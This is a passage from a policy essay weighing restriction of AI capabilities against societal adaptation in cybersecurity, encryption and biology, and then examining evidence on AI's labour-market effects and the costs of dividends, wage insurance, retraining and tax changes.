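The buffer might still be too short if several new threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner's argument also leaves out AI takeover, which people have no experience adapting to and for which controls on the largest computing clusters may remain practical.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

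*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains more systematically what defenders could do. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage.

Restriction tries to limit the development and spread of dangerous AI. Adaptation takes both as given and tries to reduce the harm that follows. It has three forms: *avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, *defence* keeps a dangerous use from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it does succeed. The cyber examples in the table come from Bernardi and colleagues, and the biological ones from Toner and from Kapoor and Narayanan.

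| | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Deliberate release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Detect intruders early; cooperate across borders to prosecute attackers | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; track access to dangerous materials |
| Defence | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share warnings | Monitor for outbreaks; stockpile protective equipment |
| Remedy | Keep backup power; practise restarting the grid; compensate victims | Expand production of vaccines and treatments quickly |

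Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Carrying out responses can be very slow, as it was with smoking, where societies took decades to act on the evidence.

Many adaptation measures work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether the attacker uses AI at all. Backup generators, for example, help a hospital in a storm as well as after a cyberattack. But adaptation requires thousands of organisations to act, whereas a restriction may need the cooperation of only a few companies.

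### Why Kapoor and Narayanan expect restriction to fail

Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary measures partly on grounds of liberty, but they also doubt that such measures would work. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It has at least been enforceable, because bomb makers need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the main techniques for building it are widely known.

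Critics of restriction ask whether its supporters would stop at banning open-weight models, requiring approval for every release, or limiting where researchers can travel. Without a stated limit, each failure of a narrow rule becomes an argument for a broader one. Relying on restriction would also make a society fragile, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system and leave few other defences.

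Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of hacking encouraging. Automated programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, when 15-year-olds brought down leading websites.

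This precedent is weaker than it looks because the older tools mostly found flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack took scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, so the scarcity of that expertise now offers less protection.

The two sides disagree less about short delays than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in testing before release if it gives defenders more time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. But they oppose a permanent system of control that needs ever more power to keep working.

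### How long the buffer lasts

The best open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on simulated attacks against a whole network. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, so it is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking.

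Epoch AI found that open models have lagged in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, but estimates vary with the test. *How far behind are open models* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

The lag is partly a choice by the companies that publish weights. Z.ai postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks adds only 8% to a six-month buffer. Other countries also don't have to wait when one government is cautious. The Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's strongest models when GLM-5.2 came out,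 according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Whether six months is enough depends on the defence. Suppose that the buffer lasts *B* months from the first demonstration of a capability, and that defenders who start immediately need *D* months. If *D* is larger than *B*, society is exposed for

*D* − *B*

months. If *D* is smaller, there is no exposure. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the ratings agency Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. The other values of *D* in the table are illustrative.

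| Defence | *D* | Exposure with a 6-month buffer | Exposure with a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a patch | 3 months | None | None |
| Rebuild a hospital's network | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Replace a widely used form of encryption | 120 months | 114 months | 108 months |

Doubling the buffer does nothing for the patch, halves the hospital's exposure and barely helps with encryption. Even the hospital benefits only if it starts work before the buffer runs out. Otherwise it will be exposed for the full 18 months, however long the buffer was.

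### Why restriction weakens over decades

Under current practice the buffer is a few months, but governments could try to lengthen it by banning the release of dangerous open-weight models. How long such a ban could last depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It uses Meta's Llama models, which come in families trained by the same method at different sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computing power adds. It attributes the remaining progress to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall 36-fold in two years and about 7,800-fold in five.

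A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 8,000 years on one Nvidia H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so today only a company with a huge data centre could do it. After two years, the same result would take about 220 chip-years. A firm with 2,800 of these chips, the point at which Plan A would require it to declare them, could finish in a month. After five years, a dozen chips could do it in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that monitoring under a treaty would have to cover more and more computing power to detect the same capability.

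This also gives an estimate of what a perfectly enforced ban on open release could achieve. Suppose that a group has a thousandth of the leading developer's computing power and nobody gives it a finished model. It could train an equivalent model after *t* years, where

6*ᵗ* = 1,000, so *t* = ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years.

A group with a hundredth of the computing power would need about 2.6 years. That delay is considerably longer than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect from restriction, and long enough to rebuild many networks, but much shorter than a long interim. The calculation assumes that better algorithms reach the group. Keeping them secret would lengthen the delay, but would require controlling what researchers may publish.

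The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and they warn that the rate may differ between small and large training runs. Bernardi and colleagues cite a slower real case, in which a company offered GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the original price after two years, a fall of about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a faster fall, perhaps 20-fold a year (80% interval: 2 to 200), for capabilities that somebody has already reached. At threefold a year, the group with a thousandth of the computing power would need 6.3 years, and at 20-fold only 2.3. The ban would last twenty years only if the annual fall stayed below about 1.4-fold.

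Algorithms can't keep getting six times more efficient every year for two decades either, since a phone could then repeat today's largest training runs in under a second. A long interim might even happen because algorithms stopped improving, which would make restriction easier. But weights that are already public would stay public, and better chips would keep making them cheaper to run.

### What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

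Anthropic tried something close to Toner's proposal in April 2026. Its Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. If open-weight models lagged by six to seven months, one with Mythos Preview's hacking ability would have been due in October or November.

AI has proved very good at finding software flaws. The French site Clubic reported that organisations recorded more than 100,000 flaws between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

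Repairs have been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on November 2, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws had therefore been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

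The ledger makes the project look worse than it is. VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. By November 30, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That total is close to the ledger's (217 + 4,866 = 5,083), so the two probably cover mostly the same flaws, and some of the apparent jump in fixes may be late record-keeping. Even so, most of the reported flaws still had no confirmed fix.

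There are too few people to check the software flaws that AI finds. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. It now offers maintainers a scanner and lets them check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

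Clubic also reported that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. With twice as many recorded flaws, the same share means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of 700. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six at the average rate. Glasswing may have reached these flaws in time, or they may have been unimportant or too recent for attackers to have used.

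Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. So even if defenders have six months to prepare for a new capability, they may have only days once a fix is public. If an attacker needs a week to build an attack and an organisation needs three months to install the update, the organisation is exposed for almost three months. Installing updates faster would help more than another delay in releasing models.

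Organisations with enough staff can do this. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", though it had to set other work aside to focus on repairs. A school or small hospital can't divert staff like that. In cybersecurity, adaptation works where somebody pays for it, and governments could do the most good by funding it where nobody else will.

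### Encryption takes years to replace

Encryption is harder to repair than a browser, because banks, governments and device makers all have to change together. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed weaknesses in cryptography that their research had found. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, but the companies announced no pause in the statement.

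Earlier replacements of cryptographic methods show how large *D* can be. In 2005, researchers published an attack on SHA-1, a method for verifying that data is unaltered. Others carried out a practical version in 2017, and the American standards agency plans to finish retiring SHA-1 by the end of 2030. In 2016, the same agency began looking for encryption that can resist quantum computers. It published the first standards in 2024, and the American government aims to complete most of the switch to them by 2035.

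Secrets that must last make the timing worse. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack exists. If a message has to stay secret for *S* months, defenders are safe only if

*D* + *S* ≤ *B*.

For medical records or the names of informants, *S* may be several decades, so no realistic buffer is long enough. Defenders have to start replacing weak encryption before anyone can demonstrate an attack on it.

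Keeping a finding secret is therefore easier to justify for encryption than for a browser flaw that developers can patch in a week. But other people can make the same discovery. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, which VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity attributes to others finding the flaws first. In December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. A pause would also delay finding out which replacements are safe. It is better to keep the details secret for a limited time while sharing them with the people who design and install the replacements.

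### Biology has a physical bottleneck

Vaccinating a population against a new disease takes far longer than sending computers a security update. COVID-19 vaccines were developed in record time, but the United States authorised its first one about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited longer. The deaths in a pandemic are also irreversible, whereas an operator can disconnect an infected computer and restore its files.

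However, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as a model. Governments can control some of these without controlling AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers, and regulators can track access to dangerous materials. Bernardi and colleagues would class these controls as avoidance, although they resemble nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models. They should last longer than controls on AI, because better algorithms make AI capabilities six times cheaper every year but don't have that effect on laboratory supplies.

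They have limits too. *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection by Chan and others, discusses how America and China could work together against misuse. One contributor, Michael O'Hanlon, points out that biological laboratories are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes, which have large, distinctive sites, and that states have never set up verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. Screening also depends on nearly every DNA supplier taking part, because an attacker turned away by nine companies can try a tenth. By contrast, a hospital that patches its computers is safer even if others don't.

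Attackers can also choose AI models from whichever country is more permissive. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. To prevent attackers from exploiting such differences, Chan proposes common safety guidelines for American and Chinese models. Chan also proposes sharing information about people who try to misuse the models and setting up an emergency hotline.

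There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking, where researchers can count flaws and fixes. In early 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matches the overall ability of a closed model from December 2025. The buffer may therefore have already ended, although overall ability is a poor guide to how much a model helps in a laboratory.

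Delaying the release of a model is easiest to defend in biology, because better vaccines and disease monitoring take years to build and one failure could be catastrophic. A delay of two or three years would be valuable if governments used it to build those defences, but screening would have to continue long afterwards.

### Matching the approach to the harm

Restriction works best when attackers need something scarce. The delay it creates is most valuable when defences are already being built but will take a long time, and when victims could not recover from an attack.

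| Harm | What to restrict | What to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on well-maintained software | The strongest models, for a few months | Faster repair and installation |
| Attacks on hospitals, schools and power grids | The strongest models, for as long as defenders are using the time | Paid security staff, new networks and backup systems |
| Weaknesses in encryption | Details of the attack, for a limited time | Early replacement across all users |
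| Engineered pathogens | Materials permanently, and the most dangerous models temporarily | Disease monitoring, protective equipment and vaccines |
| Takeover by a frontier system | Large training runs and the most capable systems | Little that anyone has tested |

Checks on leading developers, such as those Amodei proposes, fit best in the last row. They would do less to limit misuse, since a rule for the strongest closed models doesn't cover an open model released six months later. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open models.

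Over a long interim, societies have to rely mainly on adaptation to deal with most misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments are bad at it. Adaptation requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to change how they work, while an order to a few AI companies needs only a president's signature. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, which is right but slow. Until that happens, delaying the spread of dangerous AI by six months does little for a hospital that can't afford to replace its network.

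## How fast work changes and who pays for the adjustment

Governments may have to decide who pays for workplaces to adapt to AI before they know how much work it is replacing. In a long interim, AI would take over some tasks in many jobs and most tasks in a few. Employers could shrink their staff without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people retire and hiring fewer beginners, and the national unemployment rate might barely change. Workers with fewer other job offers would find it harder to ask for more pay. Sudden full automation, by contrast, would be easy to recognise, and nearly everyone would need an income other than wages.

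### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired most of the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

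The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs compares actual employment with an extended trend line, so it depends heavily on the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, uses a 2015–19 trend of 1.9% growth a year and estimates a shortfall of about 3 million, though the two estimates may also define white-collar work differently. Because small changes in the assumed growth rate add up over seven years, a trend only about 0.7 percentage points a year lower since 2019 would eliminate the gap of 1.5 million.

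A trend line also doesn't show what caused the gap. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Levanon doubts that a correction in the technology industry explains much, because the information sector accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, which has kept widening. Output in these industries has also kept growing with fewer workers, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), as one would expect if AI were raising productivity.

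However, white-collar employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it. AI therefore can't explain why growth stopped, though it may help explain why it hasn't resumed. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) raises the possibility that some employers are also cutting costs in anticipation of gains from AI. If those gains didn't arrive, these employers would have to start hiring again.

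### Young workers in exposed occupations

Comparing occupations is a better way to look for an effect of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then tracks employment by age.

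Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, which is evidence against explanations that would apply to workers of every age in these occupations. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss them more often.

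Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, but not where they mostly work with it on tasks. For workers over 40, collaborative use goes with slightly higher employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, and complements knowledge gained through practice.

They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Dropping technology firms from the data or adjusting for interest rates makes little difference, but adjusting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It is hard to say which estimate is right. The adjusted estimate understates AI's effect if AI harms graduates' jobs because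 it is good at what universities teach, but the unadjusted one overstates it if the pandemic damaged graduates' skills.

Occupations exposed to AI gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, so nearly half of the fall only reversed a pandemic boom. The other 17 points were lost after late 2022, by which time the return to normal should have been complete. A general hiring freeze could still explain some of this later fall, because it hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

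### Studies that find smaller or different effects

National data show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for the youngest workers was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the ADP figures probably overstate the national effect.

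Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users earned and worked about as much as non-users, and the results ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. Unlike the American studies of exposure, this study measures actual use. But it reveals less about applicants who never got a job, and its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks.

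The economists Lambert and Schindler blame weak junior hiring on remote work, which can make beginners harder to train. In their data from online profiles and job postings, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens a lot once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and still found the link, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data.

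Even the studies that find an effect disagree about whether it appears in wages or employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable change in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead find fewer jobs and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok's method assumes that wages in the two groups of occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful so soon after the pandemic. The 24.3% decline they report for service workers also looks too large for AI to explain, given that top earners show no significant effect.

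AI has most likely reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, by an amount nobody can yet measure well, without reducing total employment by much. That would fit the low unemployment rate. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those workers is at most about 1% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 19%).

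Waiting for better evidence would still do harm. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less and took around ten years to catch up. If a government waited five years for a convincing estimate of AI's effect, five more years of graduates might start their careers with a similar handicap. Firms that didn't hire beginners during that time would eventually be short of experienced staff.

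### Total pay can hold up while many workers lose

Whether workers as a group need compensation depends on growth as well as on automation. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, calculates how far it can fall in a growing economy before workers are worse off than they would have been without AI. Suppose that the labour share is 60% and that output per person would grow by 2% a year without AI. If AI raises growth to *g* for *T* years, workers in total lose nothing as long as their share stays above

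60% × (1.02 / (1 + *g*))*ᵀ*.

At 5% growth, labor's share of income can fall to about 45% in ten years without a loss to workers. In a long interim with 2.5% growth, it can fall only to about 54% over twenty years. If AI replaces workers without raising growth, any fall in the share is a loss to them.

The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the extreme path, growth reaches 15% a year, the labour share falls to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Yet total labour income on the extreme path is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok,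 2026) cites this result in support of the argument. But a rise in a surgeon's pay doesn't help an unemployed bookkeeper unless the government taxes the surgeon to support the bookkeeper.

### What a $25,000 dividend would cost

Plan A's citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in *Introducing Plan A*. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to

340 million × $25,000 = $8.5 trillion a year.

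American output was about $31 trillion in 2025, and the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion that fiscal year. The dividend would therefore take 27% of output and cost 1.6 times federal revenue. Paying only adults would reduce the cost to just under $7 trillion. The version that starts at $45,000 is limited to adults, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, but would still cost about $12 trillion.

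Rapid growth solves this problem almost at once. Suppose that the population and the dividend stay the same, after inflation. The dividend would fall to 5% of output, roughly what Social Security costs now, after

ln(27.4 / 5) / ln(1 + *g*)

years. That is two and a half years if the economy grows by 100% a year, 58 years if it grows by 3%, and 86 years if it grows by 2%. After twenty years of 3% growth, the dividend would still use up about 90% of federal revenue, assuming that revenue kept pace with output. With 2% growth, it would cost more than all of it.

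The net cost would be smaller than the gross cost, because the government could tax the payment back from people who don't need it. But even if it recovered half the money, the remaining $4.25 trillion would be about four-fifths of today's federal revenue.

Helping only the people who lose work is far cheaper. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Paying each of them $25,000 for one year would cost $275 billion over the decade, or $27.5 billion a year, which is about 0.5% of federal revenue. A slow-growing country could easily afford this, so the harder problem in a long interim is identifying the workers who should receive the payments.

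### Helping people without proving that AI cost them their jobs

The United States has tried to compensate workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Workers qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance only if the Labor Department agreed that trade had contributed to their layoffs. Investigators could look for evidence such as rising imports or a factory that had moved abroad. There is no such evidence when a manager decides not to replace a retiring clerk, and the manager may not know how much AI influenced the decision.

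It would be better to insure people against losing work or pay, whatever the cause. The government could then act before economists agree about AI, and if AI turned out to be harmless, few people would claim. But most existing schemes are designed for people who have had a job, so they miss those who have never had one, and the recent evidence is mainly about that group.

| Measure | Laid off and still looking | Re-employed at lower pay | Never hired |
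|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Wage insurance | Only after finding a job | Yes | No |
| Negative income tax | Yes | If the new pay is low | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Public jobs | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Dividend from shared assets | A small amount | A small amount | A small amount |

### Unemployment benefits and income support

In most American states, unemployment benefits replace part of a lost wage for up to 26 weeks while someone looks for work. They protect households: Ganong and Noel found in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (2019) that spending drops by 12% when benefits run out. The usual objection to longer benefits is that they discourage people from taking a job. Katz and Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of benefits lengthens unemployment by about a fifth of a week, so 13 more weeks would add two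 to two and a half. That is a moderate delay if people's old occupations are shrinking and they need time to find a new one.

The existing trigger for longer unemployment benefits would probably not be met during a slow decline in white-collar work. A state's permanent extended-benefits program starts paying when claimants reach about 5% of insured workers and that share is well above its level in the previous two years. People who were never hired don't file claims, and a gradual rise may never put the share far enough above its recent level. A better signal would be a rise, within each occupation, in the share of claimants who run out of benefits before they find work.

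A *negative income tax* would also reach people without a work history. The government pays a basic amount and reduces it as earnings rise. If the basic amount is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone earning $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payment ends when earnings reach $24,000. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies and recommends this one as the central policy in a gradual response. But AI agents did the assessing, so the result is closer to a structured opinion than to evidence about households.

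Experiments with cash payments offer better evidence. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and found that they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The main objections to such payments are their cost and this reduction in work, though the reduction is small. The case for introducing them would become strong if the number of young adults with neither a job nor a claim to benefits rose for several years while the rest of the economy did well.

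### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered a version to workers aged 50 and over. It paid them half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 to $37,000 would receive $4,000 a year. Congress let the wider programme lapse in 2022, so it no longer accepts new groups of workers.

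*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age for wage insurance. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The paper estimates that the programme paid for itself, because people who worked more paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits.

This seems to be the best evidence for any of these measures, though it comes mainly from factory workers who lost their jobs to trade. An office worker whose skills have permanently lost value may need help for longer than two years. Critics can object that the subsidy lets employers offer lower pay, since the government makes up part of the difference. A government could restore the scheme now and extend it to younger workers once surveys show that people leaving exposed occupations take larger pay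 cuts than other displaced workers.

### Retraining and public jobs

Retraining is the most popular answer to automation, but its record is mixed. Mathematica's large 2017 randomised evaluation of American federal job programmes found that personal help from career advisers raised earnings, but access to funding for training added little or nothing over the next 30 months. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found better results for Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications had failed, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

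Programmes that train people for particular industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials and found lasting earnings gains of well over 10%. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want, and help with problems such as childcare. But the screening selects people who are likely to succeed, so a programme for millions might do much worse.

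The jobs people need to move into are also often hard to enter. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven workers who must change occupation could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, whereas about 60% of the growing employment is in the higher-paid two-fifths. Governments could make some of these moves easier by removing requirements for credentials that a job doesn't need, which costs much less than a training course.

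The deeper objection to retraining is that AI might be able to do the new job before the trainee has learned it. Vacancies are therefore a better reason to fund training than layoffs are. A government should pay for training places in occupations where employers have struggled to fill posts for a year or more and will commit to interviewing graduates. Beginners mainly lack experience, so subsidising a first job may help them more than subsidising another course.

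Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to hire people directly in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash alone because workers can refuse a bad offer when they can easily find another job. But an accountant who has been laid off may not be suited to care work or willing to accept its pay. Public hiring is therefore easiest to justify when these services already have unfilled posts and young people's employment has fallen in several sectors at once.

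### Shifting taxes from labour to capital

Any of these measures needs money, and the federal government raises most of its revenue by taxing work. Payroll taxes alone supply about a third. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 55% without any extra growth, payroll tax revenue would fall by a twelfth, or roughly $145 billion a year, just as more people needed help.

The tax system also encourages automation. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and investment in software and equipment at about 5%. An employer might therefore replace a worker with a system that is no better and, before tax, no cheaper. According to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*, OpenAI has proposed relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and company profits. It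 has also suggested a "robot tax" on companies that cut costs by automating jobs.

Taxing AI itself is harder to defend than taxing profits. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes a tax on *tokens*, the small units of text that models process. Such a tax would rise automatically with commercial use, but it would fall equally on a firm that replaces its trainees and on a nurse who uses AI to catch errors. That is a serious flaw, because the payroll data link job losses only to the first kind of use. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody counts the tokens.

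Companies can respond to a tax on profits by moving profits abroad or investing less, so a gradual shift toward taxing them is safer than a sudden one. Governments could begin by ending the tax advantage that software has over workers, which makes sense even if AI has no effect on employment. They should go further if payroll tax revenue grows more slowly than output for several years.

### Sharing ownership

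If income moves from workers to owners, the government could make more people owners. OpenAI proposes a national wealth fund that would pay dividends to all citizens. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026) instead proposes helping middle-class households build wealth themselves, for example by starting businesses and treating their data as an asset.

Alaska has a fund of this kind, which invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But Alaska shares a lot of oil among fewer than a million people. At a return of 4% after inflation, a fund that paid every American $1,000 a year would need $8.5 trillion. One that paid $25,000 would need about $212 trillion, or almost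 seven times the country's annual output.

Stakes in a few AI companies would raise far less. Benzinga mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company. If a company were worth $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 5% stake would produce $2 billion a year at the same 4% return, or about $6 per American.

The plan Citizens Union describes would use *warrants*, rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price well above today's. These cost little now and become valuable only if the companies are extremely successful, so they work as insurance against a rapid loss of jobs. The New York politician Alex Bores compares an AI dividend to fire insurance in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). In a long interim, however, several million people could lose work while AI companies earned ordinary profits,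 and the warrants would pay nothing. A government that owned large stakes in these companies would also have a financial reason to regulate them leniently.

Public ownership of shares is the only measure here that should not wait for a signal. By the time AI profits are obviously replacing wages, share prices will already reflect those profits, and the public will pay full price. A government that wants a fund should therefore start buying shares gradually now, across the whole stock market rather than in a few AI companies, and start paying dividends only if labour's share of national income falls and stays down.

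## Whether handed-over decisions can be taken back

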